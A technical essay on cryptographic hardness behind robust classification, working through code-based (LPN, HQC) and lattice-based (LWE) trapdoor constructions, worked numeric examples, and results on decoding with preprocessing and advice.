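Modern code-based encryption is much more compact. HQC, which the American standards agency NIST chose in 2025 as a backup for lattice-based key exchange, has ciphertexts of 4433 bytes at its smallest size, less than a two-hundredth of a one-megabyte input. Its standard was still under development this October, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). HQC protects the message with a publicly known code that anyone can decode and keeps only a few sparse vectors secret, instead of hiding sparse checks in a random-looking code. It saves space by building its matrices from shifted rows, much as structured LWE does with shifted columns.

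Shifted rows would shrink the two-terabyte matrix $H$ in the same way, but they would require a new hardness assumption and can create new weaknesses. Gaborit, Aguilar-Melchor and colleagues (2025), in *Hamming Quasi-Cyclic (HQC)*, had to add a condition on whether certain vectors have an even or odd number of ones, because otherwise a simple parity count would distinguish HQC's noisy vectors from random ones. They estimate that the condition reduces security by at most one bit. Such a count almost never works against a large unstructured random code, but a matrix of shifted rows has much less randomness, so its designer has to rule out such weaknesses one by one.

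## How does the LWE version work, and what does it gain?

The LPN task needs megabyte inputs because only very sparse checks still work when bits are flipped. In LWE, every coordinate is a number modulo $q$ and the noise changes it only slightly, so a check can add up thousands of noisy coordinates and still give a usable result. Such checks are much easier to hide, so the inputs can be much smaller.

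### The task

Theorem 6.8 of Degwekar and colleagues takes $q=n^3$ and $m=n\log_2 q+2n$. An input consists of $m$ numbers modulo $q$, and the two classes are

$$D_0:\ sA\qquad\qquad D_1:\ sA+\tfrac q2\cdot\mathbf 1 ,$$

with a fresh, uniformly random secret $s$ for every input. Suppose for now that $q$ is even, so that $q/2$ is a whole number.

The distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single coordinate, measured the short way round the modulus. Modulo 64, for example, 63 and 1 are 2 apart. An adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ may therefore change all $m$ coordinates at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. By the theorem, there is an efficient robust classifier of radius $q/4m$ that no efficient learner can find.

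Learning to classify clean inputs is as easy as before. Elimination finds a parity check $h$ whose entries have an odd sum, so $h\cdot x$ is 0 on class 0 and $q/2$ on class 1. But the entries of $h$ are arbitrary numbers modulo $q$. If one entry is 300 million, changing that coordinate of the input by 1 changes $h\cdot x$ by 300 million. A robust classifier needs a parity check whose entries are small and have an odd sum.

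### What a lattice trapdoor does

The integer vectors $v$ with $Av=0$ modulo $q$ are the parity checks of the code, and they form a lattice. A lattice trapdoor for $A$ is a set of short vectors from this lattice. In the theorem, it is a matrix $T$ with entries 0 or 1 that satisfies $AT=0$ modulo $q$, so each column of $T$ is a parity check that adds up some of the coordinates. Given an input $\tilde y$, the robust classifier computes $\tilde yT$ modulo $q$. It outputs 0 if every entry of the result lies between $-q/4$ and $q/4$, and 1 otherwise.

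Take an input of class 0 and let $e$ be the vector of changes, so $\tilde y=sA+e$. Then

$$\tilde yT=sAT+eT=eT \pmod q .$$

Each entry of $eT$ is a sum of at most $m$ changes. If every change is smaller than $q/(4m)$, the sum is smaller than $q/4$ and the classifier is right.

Class 1 needs an extra condition, though the paper describes the case only as "analogous". The shift adds $q/2$ to the outcome once for every 1 in the column. If the column has an odd number of ones, these contributions add up to $q/2$ modulo $q$. The outcome then lies within $q/4$ of $q/2$, outside the interval, and the classifier correctly answers 1. If the number of ones is even, the contributions cancel. If every column of the matrix $T$ had an even number of ones, the classifier would answer 0 on both classes. The LPN version avoids this by choosing $t$ odd, but the LWE theorem has no corresponding condition.

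The classifier needs only one column of $T$ with an odd number of ones. A complete basis of the lattice would always include a vector whose entries have an odd sum, because otherwise every parity check would give 0 on the shift, the shift would be a codeword, and the two classes would be identical. But a basis has $m$ vectors, and the $T$ in the theorem has only $n\log_2 q$ columns, which is $2n$ too few. The theorem therefore has to assume that $T$ has a column with an odd number of ones.

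The modulus $q$ can also be odd, as it is where the paper takes it to be a large prime. ($n^3$ is never prime.) Rounding $q/2$ to a whole number then acts like half a unit of extra error in each coordinate, so the radius shrinks by about half a unit.

### Planting a single check

The following procedure produces a matrix together with one suitable column:

1. Draw the first $m-1$ columns of $A$ uniformly at random, and call them $\bar A$.
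2. Draw a random string $r$ of $m-1$ bits with an even number of ones.
3. Let the last column of $A$ be $-\bar Ar$, which is minus the sum of the columns that $r$ selects.

The vector $(r,1)$ is a trapdoor because $A$ times this vector is $\bar Ar-\bar Ar=0$. It has an odd number of ones, since $r$ has an even number and the last entry adds one.

Here is a small case with $n=2$, $m=4$ and $q=64$. Let the first three columns be $(10,7)$, $(25,50)$ and $(41,12)$, and let $r=101$. The selected columns add up to $(51,19)$, so the last column is $(13,45)$:

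$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10&25&41&13\\7&50&12&45\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trapdoor is $(1,0,1,1)$, so the classifier adds coordinates 1, 3 and 4 modulo 64. The secret $(3,5)$ gives the codeword $(1,5,55,8)$, for which the sum is $1+55+8=64$, or 0 modulo 64. Adding 32 to every coordinate modulo 64 gives the class 1 input $(33,37,23,40)$, for which the sum is $33+23+40=96$, or 32 modulo 64.

An adversary now changes the coordinates by $(4,-5,5,3)$. The class 0 input becomes $(5,0,60,11)$, with sum 12, which is still within 16 of 0. The class 1 input becomes $(37,32,28,43)$, with sum 44, which is nearer to 32 than to 0. The check involves three coordinates, so changes of up to 5 in each shift the sum by at most $3\cdot5=15$, which is less than 16 and too small to cause an error, but changes of 6 can cause one.

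With $r=100$ instead, which has an odd number of ones, the check would add only coordinates 1 and 4. It would still give 0 on every codeword, but the shift would contribute $32+32=64$, so both classes would look the same.

Anyone can find the trapdoor in this example by trying a few strings. For large $n$ there are too many to try. The matrix also gives nothing away, because it is almost exactly uniform. To see this, draw two selections $r$ and $r'$ independently. There are $2^{m-2}$ selections with an even number of ones, so the two coincide with probability $2^{-(m-2)}$. If they differ, some column belongs to only one of them. That column is uniformly random, so the two sums agree with probability exactly $q^{-n}$, the same as for two uniformly random columns. Coincidences raise the probability of agreement above this value by a relative amount of at most

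$$\frac{q^n}{2^{m-2}}=2^{-2n+2}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the statistical distance between $A$ and a uniformly random matrix by half the square root of the excess, which is $2^{-n}$. This distance is the largest advantage that any test can have in telling the two apart, even with unlimited computing power. The argument works for every modulus, and the theorem's value of $m$ is just large enough for it.

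A more intuitive reason is that a uniformly random matrix of this shape already has about $2^m/q^n=2^{2n}$ checks with entries 0 and 1, about half of which have an odd number of ones. The procedure adds one more and records it.

### Where lattice trapdoors come from

Miklós Ajtai used essentially this procedure in 1996. *Trapdoors for Lattices* (Micciancio and Peikert, 2011) describes his method as taking a random $\bar A$ and a secret matrix $R$ of small numbers and outputting $A=[\bar A\mid-\bar AR]$. Each column of $R$, with the matching column of the identity matrix appended, is then a short check. Micciancio and Peikert call this a "weak" trapdoor because it consists of one or more short vectors rather than a whole basis.

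Digital signatures and other advanced applications need a whole basis. In 1997 Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi proposed signing messages with a secret short basis, but each signature revealed something about the basis's shape, and Nguyen and Regev later recovered the key from a set of signatures. In 1999 Ajtai had shown how to generate a nearly uniform matrix together with a full set of short vectors. *How to Use a Short Basis* (Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan, 2008) combined this generator with a randomised signing method whose output does not depend on the basis's shape. As far as they knew, nobody had used Ajtai's generator before.

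Degwekar and colleagues cite this 2008 paper for their sampler, but it does not contain the result they state. Its version needs a prime $q$ and at least $5n\log_2 q$ coordinates, and it produces vectors of length at most $m^{2.5}$ whose entries need not be 0 or 1. The absolute values of such a vector's entries can add up to $m^3$, so the guaranteed radius would be $q/4m^3$, which is below 1 when $q=n^3$. Gentry and colleagues mention that a more careful analysis reduces the length to slightly more than $m$, which would give a useful radius, though still a smaller one than $q/4m$. Ajtai's older and weaker trapdoor, with an even number of ones in $r$, gives the theorem's full radius for the theorem's $q$ and $m$.

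Micciancio and Peikert later found that a small change makes the weak trapdoor strong. They output $A=[\bar A\mid G-\bar AR]$, where $G$ is a fixed public matrix called the gadget. Anyone who knows $R$ can combine the coordinates of a noisy codeword to cancel $\bar A$, leaving $sG$ plus small errors. When $q=2^k$, the gadget multiplies each entry $s_i$ of the secret by $1,2,4,\dots,2^{k-1}$. The last product is 0 modulo $q$ if $s_i$ is even and $q/2$ if it is odd, so it reveals the lowest bit of $s_i$ despite errors of almost $q/4$. Once that bit is known, the second-to-last product reveals the next bit, and so on until the whole secret is known.

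A classifier doesn't need the secret, because it only has to output the class. The gadget construction needs about $2n\log_2 q$ coordinates to make the matrix nearly uniform, while the single check needs only slightly more than half as many.

A single check is also the secret key of the dual cryptosystem, an encryption scheme by Gentry and colleagues. The public key includes a random matrix and one extra column, which is a secret combination of the matrix's columns with small coefficients. To encrypt a bit, the sender makes a noisy codeword from all the columns and adds $q/2$ to the last coordinate if the bit is 1. The recipient uses the secret combination to cancel the codeword and checks whether the result is closer to 0 or to $q/2$. The classification task adds $q/2$ to every coordinate, not just the last, so its secret combination must also contain an even number of ones.

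### The adversary's noise

The adversary adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $q/n^2$ to every coordinate. Since the matrix is within $2^{-n}$ of uniform, the LWE assumption applies to it directly, and the chain of indistinguishable distributions from the LPN task carries over with $q/2$ in place of the reversed bits. If no efficient test can distinguish noisy codewords from random vectors with advantage above $\delta$, an efficient learner labels at most a fraction

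$$\tfrac12+\delta+2^{-n}$$

of the perturbed inputs correctly, even if it knows $A$. (The formula in the paper's statement of the LWE assumption still has binary secrets and a fixed number of flips, apparently copied from the LPN section. The definition just before it is the correct one.)

The noise has to stay within the radius, and as printed it may not. Degwekar and colleagues cut the Gaussian off at $q/2n$, which exceeds the radius $q/4m$ by a factor of $2m/n$. Cutting it off at $q/4m$ solves the problem. The radius is

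$$\frac{q/4m}{q/n^2}=\frac{n^2}{4m}=\frac{n}{12\log_2 n+8}$$

standard deviations. This number grows with $n$, so the Gaussian hardly ever reaches the new cutoff, and the cutoff changes the adversary's noise by a negligible amount. At small sizes the repair is less harmless. For $n=256$ the radius is only about 2.5 standard deviations, and around 90 of the 6656 coordinates would exceed it in a typical input.

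### An example at realistic size

For $n=1024$, the modulus is $q=2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, and $m=1024\cdot32=32{,}768$. The radius is 8192 and the noise has standard deviation 1024. The paper's cutoff would be 524,288, which is 64 times the radius. The corrected cutoff is eight standard deviations, which a Gaussian exceeds about once in $8\cdot10^{14}$ draws. With $m$ draws per input, the corrected cutoff affects about one input in 25 billion and adds at most $4\cdot10^{-11}$ to the bound on a learner's accuracy.

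The classifier's guarantee barely holds if the check contains nearly all the coordinates. With 32,767 ones and every change equal to 8192, the sum is 268,427,264, just below $q/4=268{,}435{,}456$. But a random $r$ selects only about half of the coordinates, and a check with 16,385 ones tolerates changes of up to 16,383 in every coordinate, almost twice the radius in the theorem. The adversary's random noise has much less effect because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. It moves the sum of 16,385 coordinates by only about 131,000 on average, roughly a two-thousandth of $q/4$.

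Published tables for LWE give an estimate of how hard the task is at this size. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, by Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, lists how much noise a given $n$ and $q$ require for standard security levels. (Homomorphic encryption allows computing on encrypted data.) At the 128-bit level, every attack that their estimating software covers takes at least $2^{128}$ operations. For $n=1024$ and $q=2^{32}$, with secrets drawn from a narrow Gaussian, the smallest noise standard deviations are $2^{4.6}$ for 128 bits, $2^{13.0}$ for 192 bits and $2^{17.4}$ for 256 bits.

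The example has a smaller modulus, but the ratio of noise to modulus seems to matter much more than the modulus itself. Dividing the minimum noise by $q$ gives ratios of $2^{-27.4}$, $2^{-19.0}$ and $2^{-14.6}$, and the rows for $q=2^{64}$ give almost the same ratios. The example's ratio of $2^{-20}$ is well above the minimum for the 128-bit level but half the minimum for the 192-bit level.

The classification task uses uniformly random secrets, which are at least as hard to attack as the table's narrow ones. Given a noisy codeword with a narrow secret, an attacker can add $s'A$ for a uniformly random $s'$ to get one with a uniform secret, so any attack on uniform secrets also works on narrow ones. The noise is also large enough in absolute terms to resist Arora and Ge's attack, since its standard deviation of 1024 is far above $\sqrt n=32$.

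Such tables are estimates. Bossuat and colleagues used an August 2024 version of the software, which leaves out some combinatorial attacks, and they warn that better attacks may lower the figures.

A smaller version would be enough for 128 bits of security. At $n=750$ the ratio is $2^{-19.1}$, above the table's minimum of $2^{-20.5}$ for that dimension, and an input takes about 83 kilobytes. The radius is then only about six standard deviations, so the cutoff affects roughly one input in 45,000.

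### LWE and LPN compared

The million-row LPN task is the natural comparison, since finding its hidden checks from samples takes about $2^{117}$ rounds.

| | LPN, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ | LWE, $n=1024$ |
|---|---|---|
| One input | 8,000,000 bits (1 MB) | 32,768 numbers of 30 bits (123 kB) |
| Public matrix | 2 TB | 126 MB |
| Trapdoor | about 1 GB | 4 kB |
| Trapdoored matrix | looks uniform to efficient algorithms | within $2^{-1024}$ of uniform |
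| Distance | number of flipped bits | largest change in a coordinate |
| Radius of the efficient classifier | 1000 | 8192 |
| Radius of an unbounded classifier | more than 160,000 | about 134 million |

The clean LWE task also requires less data to learn. Slightly more than 1024 codewords are enough, which is about 130 megabytes, compared with six terabytes for LPN.

The LWE trapdoor is much smaller because one check is enough. In LPN, flipping one well-chosen input bit reverses the outcome of a check, so the classifier needs a majority vote over a million checks. In LWE, a small change to the input changes the outcome only slightly, too little to confuse a value near 0 with one near $q/2$.

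The LPN hardness proof already relies on the LPN assumption when it replaces the trapdoored matrix with a uniform one, while the LWE proof makes the same replacement without any assumption and with an error of $2^{-n}$. In the LWE task, a learner therefore gains nothing from knowing exactly how the designer made $A$, whereas in the LPN task a learner that receives $H$ in its original form can find a hidden check in about $2^{44}$ rounds.

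LPN cannot copy the statistical argument, because it would need checks with too many ones. In a uniformly random binary matrix with $2n$ rows and $8n$ columns, typically no nonzero sum of rows has fewer than about $1.7n$ ones. A planted check would need at least that many to be hidden among these sums. Its bias at noise rate $\eta$ would then be at most about $e^{-3.4\eta n}$, which is useful only if $\eta$ is at most of order $\log n/n$. At such low noise, Prange's method solves LPN in polynomial time. A check in LWE can have thousands of ones because small errors accumulate slowly compared with $q$. Designers of lattice schemes can still choose computational hiding to save space. Micciancio and Peikert describe a version of their strong trapdoor with only $n(1+\log_2 q)$ coordinates, whose matrix looks uniform only to efficient algorithms, assuming that LWE is hard.

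The radii in the table measure different kinds of robustness, and neither implies the other. The LPN classifier withstands any 1000 flips, each of which is the largest change a bit can undergo. The LWE classifier withstands changes to all 32,768 coordinates at once, each by less than a hundred-thousandth of the modulus. But it fails if an adversary adds $q/2$ to a single coordinate that the check includes, which flips just one bit when the coordinates are written in binary.

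Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also described attacks on photographs by the largest change in any coordinate, with the attacker able to shift each pixel value by about a hundredth of its range. A hundredth of the modulus here is 10.7 million, about 1300 times the efficient classifier's radius.

An unbounded classifier could still handle changes of that size. A shifted codeword is a codeword plus $q/2$ in every coordinate. For a random code, the chance that all coordinates of a given shifted codeword lie less than $q/4$ from 0 is at most $2^{-m}$. There are at most $q^n$ shifted codewords, so the probability that any of them comes that close to 0 is at most $q^n2^{-m}=2^{-2n}$. The two classes are therefore almost certainly at least $q/4$ apart, and a search for the nearest codeword or shifted codeword is correct for all changes below $q/8$, about 134 million. The theorem's radius for the efficient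 classifier is smaller by a factor of $m/2=16{,}384$. The corresponding factor in the LPN task is about 160, so the LWE trapdoor, though compact, achieves a smaller share of the robustness that is possible in principle. For example, random noise with a standard deviation of $q/100$, cut off at $q/10$, stays within the unbounded classifier's radius but makes the sum of 16,000 coordinates useless as a check.

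## When does no efficient robust classifier exist at all?

The two trapdoor tasks have an efficient robust classifier that learners cannot find. Degwekar and colleagues use the same kinds of codes with much more noise to construct tasks for which they argue that no efficient robust classifier exists. That claim has to cover even classifiers that nobody could train in practice, because the code never changes and someone with unlimited time could study it and build the findings into a polynomial-size program.

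### Why ordinary LPN and LWE are not enough

In ordinary LPN and LWE, the algorithm is fixed before the matrix $A$ is drawn. Whether a classifier exists is a question about a fixed matrix, so the classifier can be different for each $A$.

This order matters for LWE. With $n=1024$ and noise of standard deviation 1024, as in the earlier example, a uniformly random $A$ with nothing planted still has an enormous number of parity checks with entries 0 and 1 and an odd number of ones. Any of them works as a robust classifier of radius 8192. An efficient robust classifier therefore exists for practically every matrix, even if LWE is hard and nobody can find one.

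Cryptographers use "preprocessing" to mean the unlimited study of a code, and "advice" to mean the polynomial-length string it produces. Showing that no efficient classifier exists requires a problem that stays hard even with the best possible advice.

### The two assumptions

LPN with preprocessing, which is Assumption 5.4 in the paper by Degwekar and colleagues, concerns the following experiment:

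1. Draw a uniformly random matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where $m$ is polynomial in $n$.
2. An unbounded algorithm, Preprocess, reads $A$ and writes the advice.
3. An efficient algorithm $D$ receives the advice, $A$ and a string. The string is either a noisy codeword $sA+e$, where $e$ has exactly $t=rm$ ones, or uniformly random.

The assumption is that for every constant $r$ and every pair of algorithms, $D$ distinguishes the two cases with only negligible advantage. (Taken literally, "every constant" includes $r=1$, where the noise reverses every bit and the problem is easy. The intended range is presumably between 0 and ½.)

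Assumption 6.4, LWE with preprocessing, concerns the same experiment with $q=n^3$, $m=n\log_2q+2n$, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $q/100$, cut off at $q/10$. At $n=1024$ the standard deviation is 10.7 million, about 10,000 times as large as in the trapdoor task. The printed formula again has LPN's binary secrets and fixed number of flips, but the secrets should be uniform modulo $q$.

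### The best classifier as advice

Theorem 5.6 uses a random binary code with $m=8n$. Class 0 consists of the codewords, and class 1 consists of the codewords with every bit flipped. The adversary flips $2n-1$ random bits, which stays within the radius of $2n$. As before, Gaussian elimination is enough to learn to classify clean inputs. If LPN with preprocessing is hard, no efficient classifier does noticeably better than guessing on the adversary's outputs.

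The proof uses the classifier itself as the advice. Only finitely many classifiers fit within a given size limit, say $n^5$ bits, so Preprocess can try them all on the given code, calculate how often each labels perturbed inputs correctly, and output the best, $R$.

When $D$ receives a string $y$, it tosses a coin and flips every bit of $y$ if the coin lands heads. It then runs $R$ and accepts if $R$ outputs 1 after heads or 0 after tails. If $y$ is a noisy codeword, the result is a perturbed input whose class matches the coin, so $D$ accepts exactly as often as $R$ is correct. If $y$ is random, it stays random whether or not its bits are flipped, so it carries no information about the coin and $D$ accepts exactly half the time. If $R$ were correct 51% of the time on average, $D$ would have an advantage of one percentage point, which would contradict the assumption.

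The average here is over all codes, but the conclusion holds for nearly every individual code. The best classifier for each code does at least as well as guessing, so no code has a negative advantage that could offset a large one in the average. If the average advantage over guessing is $2^{-40}$, for example, at most one code in $2^{20}$ has a classifier with an advantage above $2^{-20}$.

Theorem 6.7 is the analogous result for LWE, with noise as in Assumption 6.4 and radius $q/10$. In the proof, $D$ adds $q/2$ to every coordinate instead of flipping bits.

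### Does an unbounded robust classifier exist?

A task on which efficient classifiers fail is interesting only if some slower classifier succeeds. The paper's overview states that one does, because the two classes are far apart, but neither theorem includes this claim, and the paper omits the short calculation needed to check it against the radius.

As shown earlier, the distance between the classes is the smallest number of ones in any shifted codeword. All but one of the $2^n$ shifted codewords are uniformly random strings, and about $2^{mH(\delta)}$ strings of length $m$ have at most $\delta m$ ones, where

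$$H(\delta)=-\delta\log_2\delta-(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta).$$

The expected number of shifted codewords with so few ones is therefore about $2^{\,n+mH(\delta)-m}$. For $m=8n$, this falls below 1 when $H(\delta)<7/8$, that is, when $\delta<0.295$. The value 0.295 is called the Gilbert–Varshamov distance. The classes are about $0.295m$ flips apart, so even a classifier with unlimited computing power can withstand at most about $0.147m$ arbitrary flips.

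At the theorem's radius, $2n=0.25m$, no robust classifier exists, even with unlimited computation. About half of the shifted codewords have at most $4n$ ones. Let $v$ be one of them, and pair each input $x$ of class 0 with the input $x+v$ of class 1. The two differ in at most $4n$ bits, so some string lies within $2n$ flips of both. A classifier can give that string only one label, so it fails on at least one input of every pair. Its failure rates on the two classes therefore add up to at least 100%, but the definition allows only 1% on each.

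The printed theorem still proves something, because the adversary flips its bits at random. An unbounded algorithm that looks for the nearest string in either class usually succeeds against random flips, even at $0.25m$. The expected number of wrong candidates within the adversary's distance is about $2^{-0.51n}$. The perturbed classes are therefore far apart as distributions, although no efficient algorithm can separate them. For $n=1000$ the figures are:

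| Flipped bits out of 8000 | Share | What an unbounded classifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.10 | correct for every choice of flips |
| 1180 | 0.147 | the limit for every choice of flips |
| 2000 | 0.25 | correct for nearly all random flips only |
| 2360 | 0.295 | the limit for random flips |

A simple repair is to use fewer flips, as the overview does with $0.1m$, which is within the limit. If both the radius and the number of flips are $0.8n$, the chance that two inputs from different classes lie within $1.6n$ flips of each other is about $2^{-1.2n}$, and the hardness proof still works without changes because the assumption covers every constant noise rate. One could also keep $2n$ flips and lengthen the inputs to $13n$ bits. Both repairs lower the noise rate, so they rely on a somewhat stronger case of the assumption. Anyone can add noise to a string, so hardness at a low rate implies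 hardness at higher rates, but not the reverse.

Theorem 6.7 does not need this repair. The count in the previous section showed that the classes are at least $q/4$ apart, so an unbounded classifier can handle changes below $q/8$, and the theorem's radius is only $q/10$. This leaves a large margin. For $n=1024$, the probability that two inputs from different classes are within $q/5$ of each other in every coordinate is below $2^{-12000}$. The cutoff also works here, because $q/10$ is ten standard deviations and a Gaussian sample practically never reaches it.

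### Worst-case evidence

Both theorems depend on assumptions about random codes. The proven hardness results for decoding with preprocessing are worst-case results, which show that some codes are hard to decode.

In 1990 Bruck and Naor showed that decoding linear codes stays hard in this sense even with preprocessing, and in 2001 Micciancio showed the same for the closest vector problem, which is to find the exact nearest lattice point. Feige and Micciancio, and also Regev, extended these results to approximate answers. Bogdanov and colleagues cite them as showing that estimating the distance to the nearest codeword within a certain constant factor is NP-hard even with preprocessing. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.) Khot, Popat and Vishnoi (2014), in *Almost Polynomial Factor Hardness for Closest Vector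 Problem with Preprocessing*, raised the factor for codes and lattices to $2^{\log^{1-\epsilon}n}$, which is more than any constant but less than any power of $n$. Their result assumes that some NP problems need circuits of more than quasi-polynomial size.

*CVP Is NP-Complete for Principal Cyclotomic Ideals* (Liu, Feng and Pan, 2026) gives one such proof. It reduces from the exact cover problem, which asks whether some sets in a given collection of three-element subsets of a universe together cover every element exactly once. For each universe size, the proof uses a single lattice that accommodates every possible triple. The collection affects only the target point and a distance threshold, and the target lies within that distance of the lattice exactly when a cover exists. If a polynomial amount of advice made the closest vector problem on this lattice easy, the same advice would solve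 every exact cover problem of that size. All of NP would then have polynomial-size programs, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

The lattice has to stay the same for all instances, and much of the recent progress on the closest vector problem does not meet this requirement. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced the first proof that the problem is hard to approximate within a fixed power of the dimension, $n^{1/400}$. Within days, Song (2026), in *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ and Binary Nearest Codeword*, raised the factor to almost $\sqrt n$ for lattices and almost $n$ for binary codes. Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, explains that NP-hardness at a factor of order $\sqrt n$ would imply NP = coNP, another collapse that few people expect.

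But Song's proof turns a logical formula into equations and builds the code from them, so a different formula gives a different code. Advice about that code could contain the formula's solution, so the result does not carry over to preprocessing as it stands. The introduction to *How to Round Spiky Balls into Submission*, by Aggarwal and Morolia (2026), mentions OpenAI's result but cites nothing later than 2012 for hardness with preprocessing.

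Another hardness result no longer applies. Stephens-Davidowitz and Vaikuntanathan showed that finding the exact distance to a code takes time close to $2^n$, even with preprocessing, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. That hypothesis is false because it implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. The assumption of Khot and colleagues is much weaker, and an algorithm only slightly faster than exponential does not contradict it.

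None of these results implies that random codes are hard. The lattices of Liu and colleagues are highly specific, and their targets can have several equally close lattice points, whereas a perturbed input in the repaired task has a single nearest candidate. In the Security Cryptography Whatever interview *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, said of the new closest vector results that "crypto is not in this regime at all" and called the added confidence "kind of a vibes thing". Under their assumptions, the worst-case results do rule out a general recipe that produces good advice for every code, so a successful attack on the classification tasks would have to use the fact that their codes are random.

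### Random parity checks as advice

Bogdanov and colleagues found an algorithm that does this for long codes. The algorithm requires the code to be $\beta$-balanced, meaning that every nonzero codeword has between $\frac{1-\beta}2m$ and $\frac{1+\beta}2m$ ones. Random codes almost always satisfy this with $\beta=3\sqrt{n/m}$, so they are well balanced when they are long.

The advice is a list of sparse parity checks. Preprocessing draws each one by choosing $\ell$ positions at random, allowing repeats, and adding the corresponding unit vectors modulo 2. It keeps the result if it is a parity check and starts again if not. This takes an enormous number of attempts, but preprocessing has no time limit.

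To judge a string $y$, the algorithm applies all the checks and averages the outcomes, counting +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. Write $|x|$ for the number of ones in $x$. With enough checks, the average comes close to

$$\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\left(1-2|c+y|/m\right)^{\ell}}{\sum_{c\in C}\left(1-2|c|/m\right)^{\ell}} .$$

The toy code with three blocks of three bits is small enough to verify this by hand. With $\ell=2$, 27 ordered pairs of positions give a check: nine choose the same position twice, and eighteen choose two different positions in the same block. If bit 4 of a codeword flips, only the four pairs that combine it with bit 5 or 6 fail, so the average is $(23-4)/27=19/27$. The formula gives the same value. The flipped string is at distances 1, 5, 5 and 7 from the four codewords, so the numerator is $(49+1+1+25)/81$, the denominator is $(81+9+9+9)/81$, and their ratio is $19/27$.

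In a large balanced code, only the nearest codeword matters. Bogdanov and colleagues choose $\ell$ to be about $2n/\log_2(1/\beta)$, which makes each term from a distant codeword at most $2^{-2n}$. There are $2^n$ codewords, so all these terms together contribute at most $2^{-n}$. If a fraction $\eta$ of the bits has flipped, the average is close to

$$(1-2\eta)^{\ell}\approx e^{-4\eta n/\log_2(1/\beta)},$$

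whereas for a string far from the code it is practically zero.

The algorithm can also correct the errors by trying to flip each bit in turn. The average rises if the bit was wrong and falls if it was correct. With enough checks, the same advice works for every string within the permitted distance, so it works even if an adversary chooses which bits to flip after seeing the advice.

Polynomially many checks are enough if the average stays above one over a polynomial, which requires $\eta n/\log(1/\beta)$ to be at most of order $\log n$. If $m$ is at least $n^{1+c}$ for some constant $c>0$, then $\log(1/\beta)$ is of order $\log n$, and the algorithm tolerates noise rates of order $\log^2n/n$. Prange's method tolerates only rates of order $\log n/n$ in polynomial time.

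The classification task needs only one small change, which is to make $\ell$ odd. Bogdanov and colleagues use an even $\ell$, so every check has an even number of ones and gives the same outcome on a string and its bitwise complement. With an odd $\ell$, the same calculation gives a positive average for class 0 and a negative one for class 1. A long random code therefore has an efficient robust classifier at noise rates of order $\log^2n/n$, even without planted sparse checks. Bogdanov and colleagues warn cryptographers who use LPN at such low noise about using one code for a long time, as a classification task does.

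The algorithm is far too slow at the task's constant noise rate. With $\eta=0.1$ and inputs of polynomial length, the exponent $\eta n/\log(1/\beta)$ is at least of order $n/\log n$. The task's code is also too short to be well balanced. For $m=8n$, the general guarantee gives $\beta=3\sqrt{1/8}\approx1.06$, which is vacuous because every string is 1-balanced. The true value is about 0.41, because the lightest codewords have about $0.295m$ ones. The theorems require $\beta$ below 1/6 to recognise noisy codewords and below 1/8 to correct them. Even without those limits, $\log(1/\beta)$ would be a constant, and the exponent would have the same order as Prange's.

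Even for long codes, the gain is mostly asymptotic. The proof uses roughly $72m \cdot e^{8\eta n/\log_2(1/\beta)}$ checks, while Prange's method needs about $e^{\eta n}$ attempts. The proof's exponent is smaller only if $\beta < 1/256$, and the general guarantee for random codes ensures this only when the input length reaches about $590{,}000n$.

A different choice of checks would not help much. Suppose that every nonzero parity check of the code has at least $d$ ones. Random noise then makes each check nearly a coin flip, with a bias that shrinks exponentially in $\eta d$. A classifier that counts failed checks and compares the count with a threshold needs the average count to differ by at least one between the strings it accepts and those it rejects, so the number of checks must be exponential in $\eta d$. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that at least

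$$\tfrac17\,e^{\min(\eta d/6,\;3n)}$$

checks are necessary, and for most codes $d$ is at least $n/(2\log_2 m)$. For codes of polynomial length this matches what their algorithm achieves, up to constants in the exponent.

Their precise statement is for long codes, but the reasoning also applies at rate 1/8. For $n=1000$ and 800 random flips, the bias calculated earlier for the sparsest checks is so small that a classifier of this kind needs at least about four trillion checks to be right on all perturbed inputs. The earlier estimate for majority votes was far higher.

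The proof also covers classifiers that divide the possible counts into several intervals and label each one, but not classifiers that combine many different counts. Bogdanov and colleagues note that no one has ruled out that every code has an efficient decoder with just one more layer, "a polynomial-size threshold of thresholds of parities". A small neural network on top of parity checks has this form. Proving that no such network decodes random codes would require a breakthrough in complexity theory, so Theorem 5.6 must rely on an assumption.

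### Short dual vectors as advice

The corresponding algorithms for lattices are twenty years old. Their advice consists of vectors from the dual lattice, which contains the vectors whose inner product with every lattice point is an integer. If $v$ is a dual vector and $y$ a target point, then $\cos(2\pi\, v\cdot y)$ equals 1 whenever $y$ is a lattice point, and if $v$ is short, it falls slowly as $y$ moves away from one. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev draw many short dual vectors at random from a Gaussian distribution and average these cosines. As a function of $y$, the average has a Gaussian-shaped peak at every lattice point. With polynomial advice, this method estimates the distance from a target to any lattice within a factor of $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, where $n$ is now the lattice's dimension.

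Yi-Kai Liu, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Daniele Micciancio used the same kind of advice to find the nearest lattice point. Let $\lambda$ be the length of the shortest nonzero lattice vector. To keep neighbouring hills apart, their width must be of order $\lambda/\sqrt n$. At distance $d$ from the nearest lattice point, the height is then roughly $e^{-nd^2/\lambda^2}$, up to a constant in the exponent. An average over $N$ dual vectors has a random error of about $1/\sqrt N$, so the hill remains visible up to a distance of order

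$$d\approx\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}} .$$

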